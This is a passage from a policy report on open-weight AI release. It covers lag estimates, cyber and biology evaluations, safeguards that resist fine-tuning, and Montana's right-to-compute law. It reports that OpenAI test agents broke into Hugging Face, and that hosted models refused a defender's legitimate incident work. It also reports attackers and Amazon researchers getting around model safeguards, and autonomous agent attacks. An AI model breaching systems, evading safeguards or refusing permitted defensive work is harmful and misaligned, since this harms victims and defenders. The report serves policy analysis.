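Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently. But a foreign developer could publish a comparable model, making it available to adversaries, defenders and opportunists on the same day. If most substitutes arrived this way, withholding would delay all three groups about equally and give adversaries no advantage. The argument that restriction favours adversaries is strongest when they rely on theft or other routes closed to defenders.

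An organization that downloads a model may not be able to use it right away. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running its open model Kimi K3, which a state agency could afford more easily than a small hospital. When Commey extended the baseline to include delays between download and use, immediate release with safeguards beat defenders-first release only if defenders could start using the published weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries could.

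The model also fits hacking better than biology. It assumes that defenders with the same technology can offset some of what attackers do, which is reasonable for software flaws but less so for a new pathogen, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software fixes. Commey also discounts the future at 35% a year, so ordinary harm five years after a release counts for only about a sixth as much as harm today. A separate penalty for irreversible losses is meant to cover lasting damage, but the user has to choose its size. The model therefore can't determine how much weight to give the catastrophes that concern Seger and colleagues.

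### What a regulator would have to measure

Commey lists six unknowns that a real decision would depend on:

- how long sophisticated adversaries need to find an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders need to find one they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into protection that works
- how many attackers only a free public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
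- how much extra defensive work broad access produces, and whether a model makes attack or defence cheaper
- how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive data on their own systems.

Some of these are much easier to measure than others. Providers could count the legitimate security requests their models refuse, and software maintainers could record how long repairs take. Trials could estimate how much a model helps unskilled people, but not how many would commit a crime. Intelligence agencies may know something about hostile states' access to substitutes but are unlikely to publish it. Test scores showing an open model a few months behind a hosted one do not directly measure any of the six.

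A regulator also has reason not to rely entirely on developers for the answers. A company that sells hosted access earns money from withholding the weights whether or not this makes anyone safer, and one that publishes them may gain users and weaken its competitors while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

Commey recommends setting out in advance what would reopen each release decision, such as a new foreign model, a sharp fall in running costs or defenders' failure to deploy promised protections. These reviews would matter most when a model is withheld, because they would give developers and users some protection against a temporary restriction becoming permanent.

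## What tests and incidents show about open models since 2025

Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones. That lag limits how long withholding weights can delay misuse. There is much less evidence on how much harm the delay prevents, because it has to come from laboratory trials and from attacks that someone happened to detect.

### How far open models trail

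Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day of that period, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the test results, even if its actual score was lower. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

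Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, just above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

Open models show little sign of catching up on this index. In October 2025, Epoch AI put their average lag at three months, using data going back to January 2023.

The true gap is probably wider than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions aren't published, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

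The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, saw something similar in GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older. GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a public programming test and by 19 on a private one that CAISI wrote. The two tests measure different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Still, Z.ai had advertised the model as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

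### The gap in hacking

A general score may be a poor guide to dangerous abilities, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open models AISI tested in 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, some that a data analyst could do and some that require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because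 it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag between closed and open models does not predict whether open models will repeat these jumps. The lag is the time an open model takes to match a closed one, so it can stay at a few months while the difference in ability on a given day becomes very large.

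The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that difference. It tested Moonshot AI's next model shortly before the company published its weights. One part used the same simulated network. The other gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and checked whether they could exploit a flaw to run arbitrary code.

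| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Best record of complete attacks | None | 1 in 10 attempts | 7 in 10 attempts |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 completed one attack, and the testers concluded from it that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence about whether it could attack a well-guarded bank. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate test by the security company Irregular, also found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but Kimi K3 solved none of the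 tasks in the hardest set.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from October 16, 2026, that combines several hacking tests. It places Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, first among open models and level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In August, the company had reported a more favorable result, a score of 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer's results on one or two tests are evidently a poor basis for deciding that restriction has become pointless.

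If these estimates are right, withholding a model's weights gives defenders roughly half a year before a comparable model is free to download. That is enough time to fix a list of known flaws, but probably not to replace old systems in hospitals and power stations.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version. Its staff knew that other people would alter the models, so they estimated the worst case by training versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then comparing them with other models. California's SB 1047 would have required similar testing for later modifications.

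Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Even the altered versions did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" level of danger in both fields. gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open models do, but not substantially more. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

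*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models, some of them open, were within five points of a human expert's estimated score. Zhang says OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but OpenAI's own wording was weaker.

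The finding that gpt-oss added little risk depended on rival open models already being nearly as good. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed about as well on those laboratory questions. One objection to this reasoning is that small increases in risk add up over successive releases.

OpenAI was also judging a model that it wanted to release, and its testers could find only what they managed to elicit. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that such tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI's approach was still more demanding than testing a model with its refusals intact, from which a developer learns very little about an open release.

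### Safeguards that survive release

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its original weights, the model's refusals were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack on a piece of software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs it can remove the refusals altogether.

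O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried a different kind of protection in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model would lack the knowledge rather than refuse to share it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million word fragments of text about biological threats. Filtering outperformed earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, by more than a factor of ten.

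Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But it makes the model less useful to people who need the missing subject, such as a vaccine researcher who wants a private model that understands dangerous viruses. They would have to get special permission to use a hosted model, or do without.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a question, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for, and does little against a trained biologist with access to a library. The 300 million fragments were also only about 1/1,800 of the roughly 550 billion the models had first trained on, so a well-funded group could use many more than the researchers did. And the models were far smaller than today's leading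 open ones, which may be able to work out some of the information that filtering removed.

The method probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove papers on making viruses more infectious from the training data and keep most of the other biology. But finding flaws in software takes the same understanding of programs as writing good code, so removing that understanding would also make the model much worse at programming.

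Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have worked on modular training, which is meant to keep risky knowledge in a separate part of the model. The developer could then publish the model without that part and keep the full version on its own servers for approved users. This would help the vaccine researcher, who could apply to use the full version, but without the privacy of running it locally.

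A related experiment by Shilov and colleagues at Anthropic, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), shows why developers might prefer this to filtering. People who label billions of documents make mistakes, and a filter lets through any harmful document labelled harmless. Shilov's team trained a small model on English Wikipedia, steered its knowledge of biology into particular weights and then deleted them. When some labels were wrong, the model lost more knowledge of biology than a filtered model did for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring the biology took seven times as much further training as it did with a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. That is an improvement, but ordinary biology on Wikipedia differs greatly from a commercial model's knowledge of pathogens. If the other method can be reversed with little training, seven times as much may still be affordable.

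None of these protections makes an open release as controllable as a hosted service. But a regulator could ask open developers for them, rather than only for refusals that users can remove, and most users would still get nearly everything they wanted from the model.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Most evidence about biological misuse comes from written tests, which can't show whether a model's advice helps someone in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues examined this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material.

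Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference is too small to mean anything by itself. The models also made no statistically significant difference to any single task.

The models may still have helped, though. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, but this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

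With only nine completions, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the main outcome. A standard calculation gives a range for the effect of using a model, from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. At the upper end, models would have nearly doubled the completion rate, which is a large effect to leave open when planning policy against a rare but catastrophic act.

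The result is still valuable because it shows that, contrary to a common inference, models that scored close to experts on written tests did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. Many of the novices presumably failed for reasons that no text could fix, such as clumsy technique. A regulator who relied on written scores alone would have overestimated the danger in mid-2025.

The trial's results may not apply to later models. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with a hosted model from December 2025, so people can already download a model more capable overall than those in the trial. Developers have also become less confident. The *International AI Safety Report* says several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in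 February 2026 that Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, which the trial did not study. The most useful evidence would be a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Attacks that used open models

Hackers have begun to use open AI tools in real attacks, but the published cases are hard to interpret. The most serious was an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, an automated system mapped 21 connected government systems over about four days, broke into 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream discovered the operation when it found the attackers' files online.

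CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says the hackers used open-source models, but the two tools it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent programs. These programs give a model goals, memory and access to other software, and they can usually work with hosted models as well as downloaded ones. The case is therefore good evidence that freely available AI software can help attackers, but weaker evidence about open weights. The attackers also got past the safeguards with a deception that people could try on a hosted model. Dream stressed that building the system had taken considerable skill and adjustment.

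A second campaign involved a named open-weight model, DeepSeek. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a hacker using it as the main model for attacks, after the hacker's agent had exposed its files to the internet by mistake. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) explains that the agent chose targets and launched attacks after a single human instruction, but that ordinary good security settings stopped it. The damage investigators could confirm came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks*. DeepSeek also sells hosted access to its models, so using one doesn't require a download.

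Attackers have used hosted models too. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had stopped an espionage campaign run largely on its own model. The company was able to detect the campaign and cut it off. Attacks that use a model on the attackers' own machines are less likely to be discovered, so a count of known cases would make open models look safer than they are.

The size of the largest open models gives some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Size gives less protection against attackers who rent access to an open model from a company that runs it. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's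 V4-Pro. V4-Pro was clearly less capable than Opus in these attacks, but a criminal could make some 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The company renting out the model could notice the attacks and close the account, though.

Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's open code before the update reaches users. In a study from October 29, 2026, skilled researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a current open model, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. A victim would have had to click only once. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each, which many criminal groups could afford. The result also weakens the old argument that publishing code helps defenders most, at least until software makers can deliver fixes as fast as they publish them.

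### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The best-known defensive use of an open model also dates from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use leading American models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests, Axios reports. The company used GLM-5.2 instead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that fending off the attack took real effort and the use of open-weight models.

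Providers can't easily avoid refusals like these, because an investigator has to show the model the intruder's commands and code and ask what they do, which looks much like asking for help with an attack. GLM-5.2 works on attack code when nobody states a malicious purpose. CAISI recorded this as a weakness in its safeguards, but it was probably part of what made the model useful here.

Hugging Face's experience shows that a hosted model's safeguards can block a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that the defender can use an open model instead. The defender may not need the best model available, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading models but complied with the requests. Restrictions on open weights would not have prevented the breach, because a closed company's own models carried it out.

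One case doesn't show how often hosted models refuse defenders, or how much worse the breach would have been without GLM-5.2. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because its staff run large models for a living. A hospital might have had neither the hardware nor the expertise to run the model. Hosted providers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, but a small organisation may not think to apply until an attack has started.

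Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, from the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Delangue's company depends on open models, which is a reason to want independent evidence for his claim. Papadatos's objection applies most to organisations that are slow to install fixes and least to software companies that find and repair flaws themselves.

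Z.ai reports larger numbers for defensive use, saying its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that includes the Linux kernel. These are the company's own figures, and they count flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls and let selected security partners use the model, a small version of the defenders-first policy in Commey's model. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, a two-week head start would succeed only about 9% of the time.

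## Right-to-compute laws in the American states

Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission to download GLM-5.2 and run it during the break-in. Some state legislators want to guarantee that freedom by law. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). It still appears to be the only state with one.

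### What Montana's Act says

The main rule in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government actions that restrict people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This essentially extends strict scrutiny from restrictions on speech to restrictions on chips and software.

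The Act's definition of computational resources covers any tool or infrastructure that helps people process, store or send information. That includes laptops, downloaded models, encryption programs and data centres. It also includes analog tools, so a literal reading would cover filing cabinets. Government actions include state laws, local ordinances, permits, tests and conditions.

A compelling interest must be "of the highest order" and impossible to achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

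- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk-management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or stopping nuisances, such as noise, from data centre buildings.

The list isn't exhaustive, so a court would surely accept preventing a pandemic as well.

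The main sentence of Montana's Act contains a badly placed clause, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The clause may mean that every restriction on computing infringes those rights, so the government must always pass the Act's test. If it instead means that the test applies only after a challenger has proved an infringement, the Act changes little, because Montana's courts already apply strict scrutiny to laws that infringe fundamental rights. The Act's findings support the broader reading, since they apply the test to "any restrictions" on lawful computing, but findings usually carry less weight than the rule itself.

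The Act imposes one duty on AI users. If an AI system helps control critical infrastructure, such as a power station, the operator must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. The operator can write it after switching the system on, no official has to approve it, and the Act sets no penalty for failing to write one.

The bill's original title, recorded in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), referred to "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", but legislators replaced the shutdown duty with the written policy. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) still describes a shutdown mechanism and an annual review as part of Montana's law, although the final text requires neither.

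Another clause states that the Act does not pre-empt federal law, which no state law can override. The Act therefore does not protect Montana companies from chip export rules or from any federal licensing system Congress might create.

### A state licence for training

Suppose a Montana agency required a licence to train any model above 10^26 FLOP. The Act explicitly covers permits, and training is plainly a use of computers. The agency might argue that unlicensed training isn't a "lawful purpose", but that argument could exempt any ban from the Act, so a court would probably reject it.

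If the court required proof of an infringement, the developer could say that it needed permission to use its own chips, which affects property. The developer might also have to show an effect on expression, because the Act refers to "property *and* free expression". That would again raise the unsettled question of whether training a model or publishing its weights is speech.

The agency would then have to show that the licensing requirement was necessary. Preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest, but a developer refused a licence in Montana could train the same model in Wyoming, and Montanans could download it. The developer could also cite California's SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, as a less restrictive alternative. A court would probably strike down the requirement. Developers' ability to train models in another state would count against almost any state rule on catastrophic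 risk, however strong the evidence of danger.

### A city's limit on data centres

A court in Missoula may soon have to apply the Act to a local limit on data centres. In October 2026 the city council broadened its definition of a data centre to stop them from expanding within the city. CubCloud AI, a local firm that provides computing to other businesses, sued the city. Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026) reports that the company has 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial area. CubCloud wants to add a building that it says would cause no noise, smells or other nuisance. The city attorney replies that the Act doesn't let data centre companies "locate wherever they please", according to MTPR's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026).

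The city's best argument is that zoning controls land and leaves CubCloud free to own computers and run them elsewhere. But the Act covers ordinances and infrastructure, and it lists data centre nuisances as a compelling interest, an example legislators would hardly have needed if the Act did not apply to local rules on data centres.

If the Act applies, a limit on noise at the property line should survive a legal challenge. A rule that stops a small, quiet building because other data centres are huge looks poorly tailored. The city's zoning also resembles a ban. Fairbanks reported in July, in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*, that the new zoning allowed data centres only in heavy industrial areas and that the city had none, so a company would have to ask for rezoning. It is harder to predict whether limits based on electricity demand would survive. Heavy demand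 isn't normally a nuisance, so the city would need to prove separately that reducing it was a compelling interest.

Other officials have struggled with the same question. In June, Kidston's *Missoula County to consider temporary ban on new data centers* reported that the county was planning a one-year pause on new data centres, and that its planning director knew of no state rule that would limit the county's powers. By November the county's lawyers had advised that the Act probably makes an outright local ban "untenable", according to Kidston's *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations*. The county may still be able to regulate noise, backup power, water use and location. KPAX's *Missoula community members craft proposed data center zoning regulations* reports that residents have drafted more than 70 pages of zoning rules that they hope are narrow enough. The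 chair of Yellowstone County's commission said "We don't know what we have the power to do" in an interview for Vanderby's *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (2026).

Montana's earlier law on cryptocurrency mining is much easier to follow than its Right to Compute Act. Montana Code Annotated's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets* (2025) lists what local governments may not do, such as keeping mining businesses out of industrial zones. An official can tell from that list whether a restriction is allowed, whereas under the Right to Compute Act a judge has to decide.

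### A duty to label AI output

Suppose a state agency required people to label any AI-generated material they publish. They could still own a computer and run any model on it, so the agency could argue that the rule restricts nothing the Act protects. A challenger would reply that the label is a "condition" on using the software. The challenger's argument is stronger if the software itself must add the label, because the owner then can't use the program without labeling its output.

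Even if the Act applies, a duty to label realistic fake videos of election candidates would have a good chance of being upheld, because the Act recognises preventing deception as a compelling interest. A duty to label every email that a model helped to write would be unlikely to survive, since most such emails deceive nobody. The Act's example about deepfakes covers people who know what they are distributing, so the agency would need some other justification for punishing a person who innocently reposts one. The First Amendment would limit compulsory labels even without the Act.

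### Whether a later law could override the Act

These predictions would change if the legislature itself passed the rule. The Act covers "any law" the state enacts, but one legislature generally can't bind the next, and courts usually follow a later, more specific statute when two conflict. The Act doesn't require a later law to mention it. Ellie Boldman, a state senator, has requested a bill for the 2027 session that would ban large data centres throughout Montana (Boldman 2026, *Viewpoint*). If the bill passed, the Right to Compute Act alone probably wouldn't stop the ban.

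An opponent would have to rely on the state constitution. The Act's findings say the constitutional rights to property and free expression already "embody" a right to own and use computers. If Montana's Supreme Court agreed, no ordinary statute could take that right away. But judges decide what the constitution means, and they could reject the legislature's view.

No court appears to have interpreted the Act by early December 2026. The Missoula case may not settle whether a later statute overrides the Act, because it concerns a city ordinance. Legislators may also change the law before a court rules. The Yellowstone commissioners have asked them to confirm that counties keep their zoning powers, according to KTVQ's *Yellowstone County commissioners make move to gain more control over data centers*.

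### Bills in other states

New Hampshire legislators proposed a constitutional amendment, which a later statute could not override. It would let people "freely access, use, and employ computation resources", as quoted in Thierer's *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392* (2026). Amendments in New Hampshire need approval from three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters, and supporters were still trying to advance this one in early 2026.

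New Hampshire legislators also tried an ordinary bill, HB 1124, which based the right on privacy as well as property and expression. A House committee backed it 15 to 0, and the House passed it in March 2026 (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). In May the Senate sent it for further study instead of voting on it, and it did not become law.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted a model *Right to Compute Act* in August 2025. It copies the main sentence of Montana's law, including the unclear clause about infringement, but leaves out the duty to write a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure.

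Ohio's HB 392, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, is clearer. The committee version drops the clause about infringement and protects the "lawful use, development, deployment, or possession" of computational resources. It binds local governments and state agencies but expressly not the legislature, so it clearly does not limit future statutes. The bill is evidently based on Montana's text, since it repeats the same mistake in the number of an international AI standard (4200 instead of 42001). A House committee approved the bill in June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August.

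Legislators in South Carolina and Virginia have introduced similar bills. West Virginia has taken a more direct approach with a law that overrides local regulation of data centres, according to Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block*.

### Moving the burden of proof

The right-to-compute movement grew out of campaigns for encryption and cryptocurrency, but AI regulation gave it a new purpose. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* reports that California's SB 1047 alarmed Steve Cobb, who developed an early model policy. Keith Ammon, who introduced New Hampshire's amendment, objected to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and feared that regulation would leave "three giant companies" in control.

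Supporters of right-to-compute laws mainly argue that the government should have to prove a restriction is needed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, says the right makes innovators "innocent until proven guilty". Jake Morabito of ALEC told New Hampshire legislators that the government would have to justify new burdens before they took effect (Morabito, 2026, *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*). Taylor Barkley adds in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) that states already punish fraud and harassment, so they can act against harmful conduct without banning tools.

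The change could help a small company. Courts normally uphold a zoning rule unless the company challenging it shows that it has no reasonable link to a legitimate purpose. Under the Act, the city must instead produce evidence that its rule is necessary. That should discourage officials from copying a rule written for a huge facility and applying it to a server room.

The same change is riskier for open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Morabito wants governments to concentrate on "tangible, proven threats", but Montana's standard, "demonstrably necessary", is less demanding. A court could find that a rule met it on the basis of laboratory trials or safety tests, before anyone was hurt. Even so, if the evidence is evenly balanced, the Act favours release. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, called the idea "deeply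 out of touch" and said legislators had already acted too late on social media.

Some supporters think the bills still leave governments too much power. The Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) argues that Ohio's deepfake exception doesn't specify whose conduct it covers, so officials could use it to punish a model's developer for a deepfake that a user made. Montana's law avoids most of that problem by referring to people who knowingly distribute the material.

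### Large data centres and locked devices

Critics say these laws mainly protect large data centres and AI companies. Leslie Zellers, a lawyer with the Local Solutions Support Center, which helps local governments resist state interference, calls the bills "a coordinated effort by special interests" to block local regulation. Supporters of Montana's law openly wanted investment. The Frontier Institute, the think tank behind the bill, said in the Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* that the bill would help make the state a "world-class destination" for AI and data centres.

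The Act has no size limit, so it protects a home PC under the same test as the data centre that Quantica Infrastructure is building on about 5,000 acres near Broadview. The disputes reported so far concern data centres, and Montana had few rules against home computers for the Act to remove. Both facts support the critics, although the company suing Missoula is not a technology giant. The company's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, told MTPR that much larger data centres should face strict regulation.

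A size threshold would answer much of this objection. The Act's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, is backing a draft bill to stop electricity companies from passing data centres' costs on to households. It would apply to new customers that need at least 5 megawatts, according to Szpaller's *Lawmakers don’t want ratepayers saddled with data center costs*. Legislators could use a similar figure to let local governments regulate large facilities more freely while keeping the strict test for everyone else. The law would probably lose some support from people who want it to attract data centres.

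The other objection is that Montana's Act restrains only state and local government. It comes from the older tradition of Stallman and Doctorow, who worried about companies as well as governments. Under the Act, a manufacturer can still sell a phone that runs only approved software, and a bank can still use remote attestation to turn away a customer who has altered their operating system. The Act also does not change copyright law, including the federal ban on distributing tools that break copy protection.

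Supporters can fairly reply that bills of rights usually restrain governments, and that a customer who dislikes a locked phone can buy another. The second point is weaker if every bank and film service requires attestation, because an unlocked device would then be of little use. A state would need a separate law to protect owners from that, such as one requiring manufacturers to let people install their own software. If a state agency or a city imposed such a rule instead, a manufacturer might challenge it under the right to compute, since the manufacturer's software and servers are computational resources too.

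## The June 2026 export order against two hosted models

Montana's Right to Compute Act doesn't bind the federal government. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals use its newest hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours, and the public could not use Fable again until July 1. The United States had never before used export law against particular AI models.

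### How export law reaches software

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad, mainly those with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, which define "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing a machine's design abroad can therefore count as an export.

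An export can also take place inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the rules treat this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. This rule doesn't apply to object code, or to colleagues who are permanent US residents.

BIS usually publishes a list of what it controls, but it can also privately notify a company by letter that a particular transaction needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it announced wider restrictions.

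Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, the rules stop applying to software or technology once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for instance by posting it on an open website. Officials refused to extend a similar exemption to encryption in the 1990s. They had not excluded AI models, so a developer that posted a model's weights could rely on the exemption in section 734.7.

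### The diffusion rule

The first American attempt to control the export of model weights was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last days in office. Besides limiting exports of chips country by country, the rule would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models because, as *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains, nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since guarding their weights would have achieved little if anyone could download something better.

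In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which it said would have stifled innovation, and it stopped enforcing the rule. Lawyers describe the rule's status differently because the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. In practice, no export control on AI models was in force in June 2026. Even if enforced, the rule would have covered only model weights, so it would not have stopped a foreigner from using a hosted model.

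### From the launch to the last letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and separate programs called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers, found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

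At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes his instructions. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

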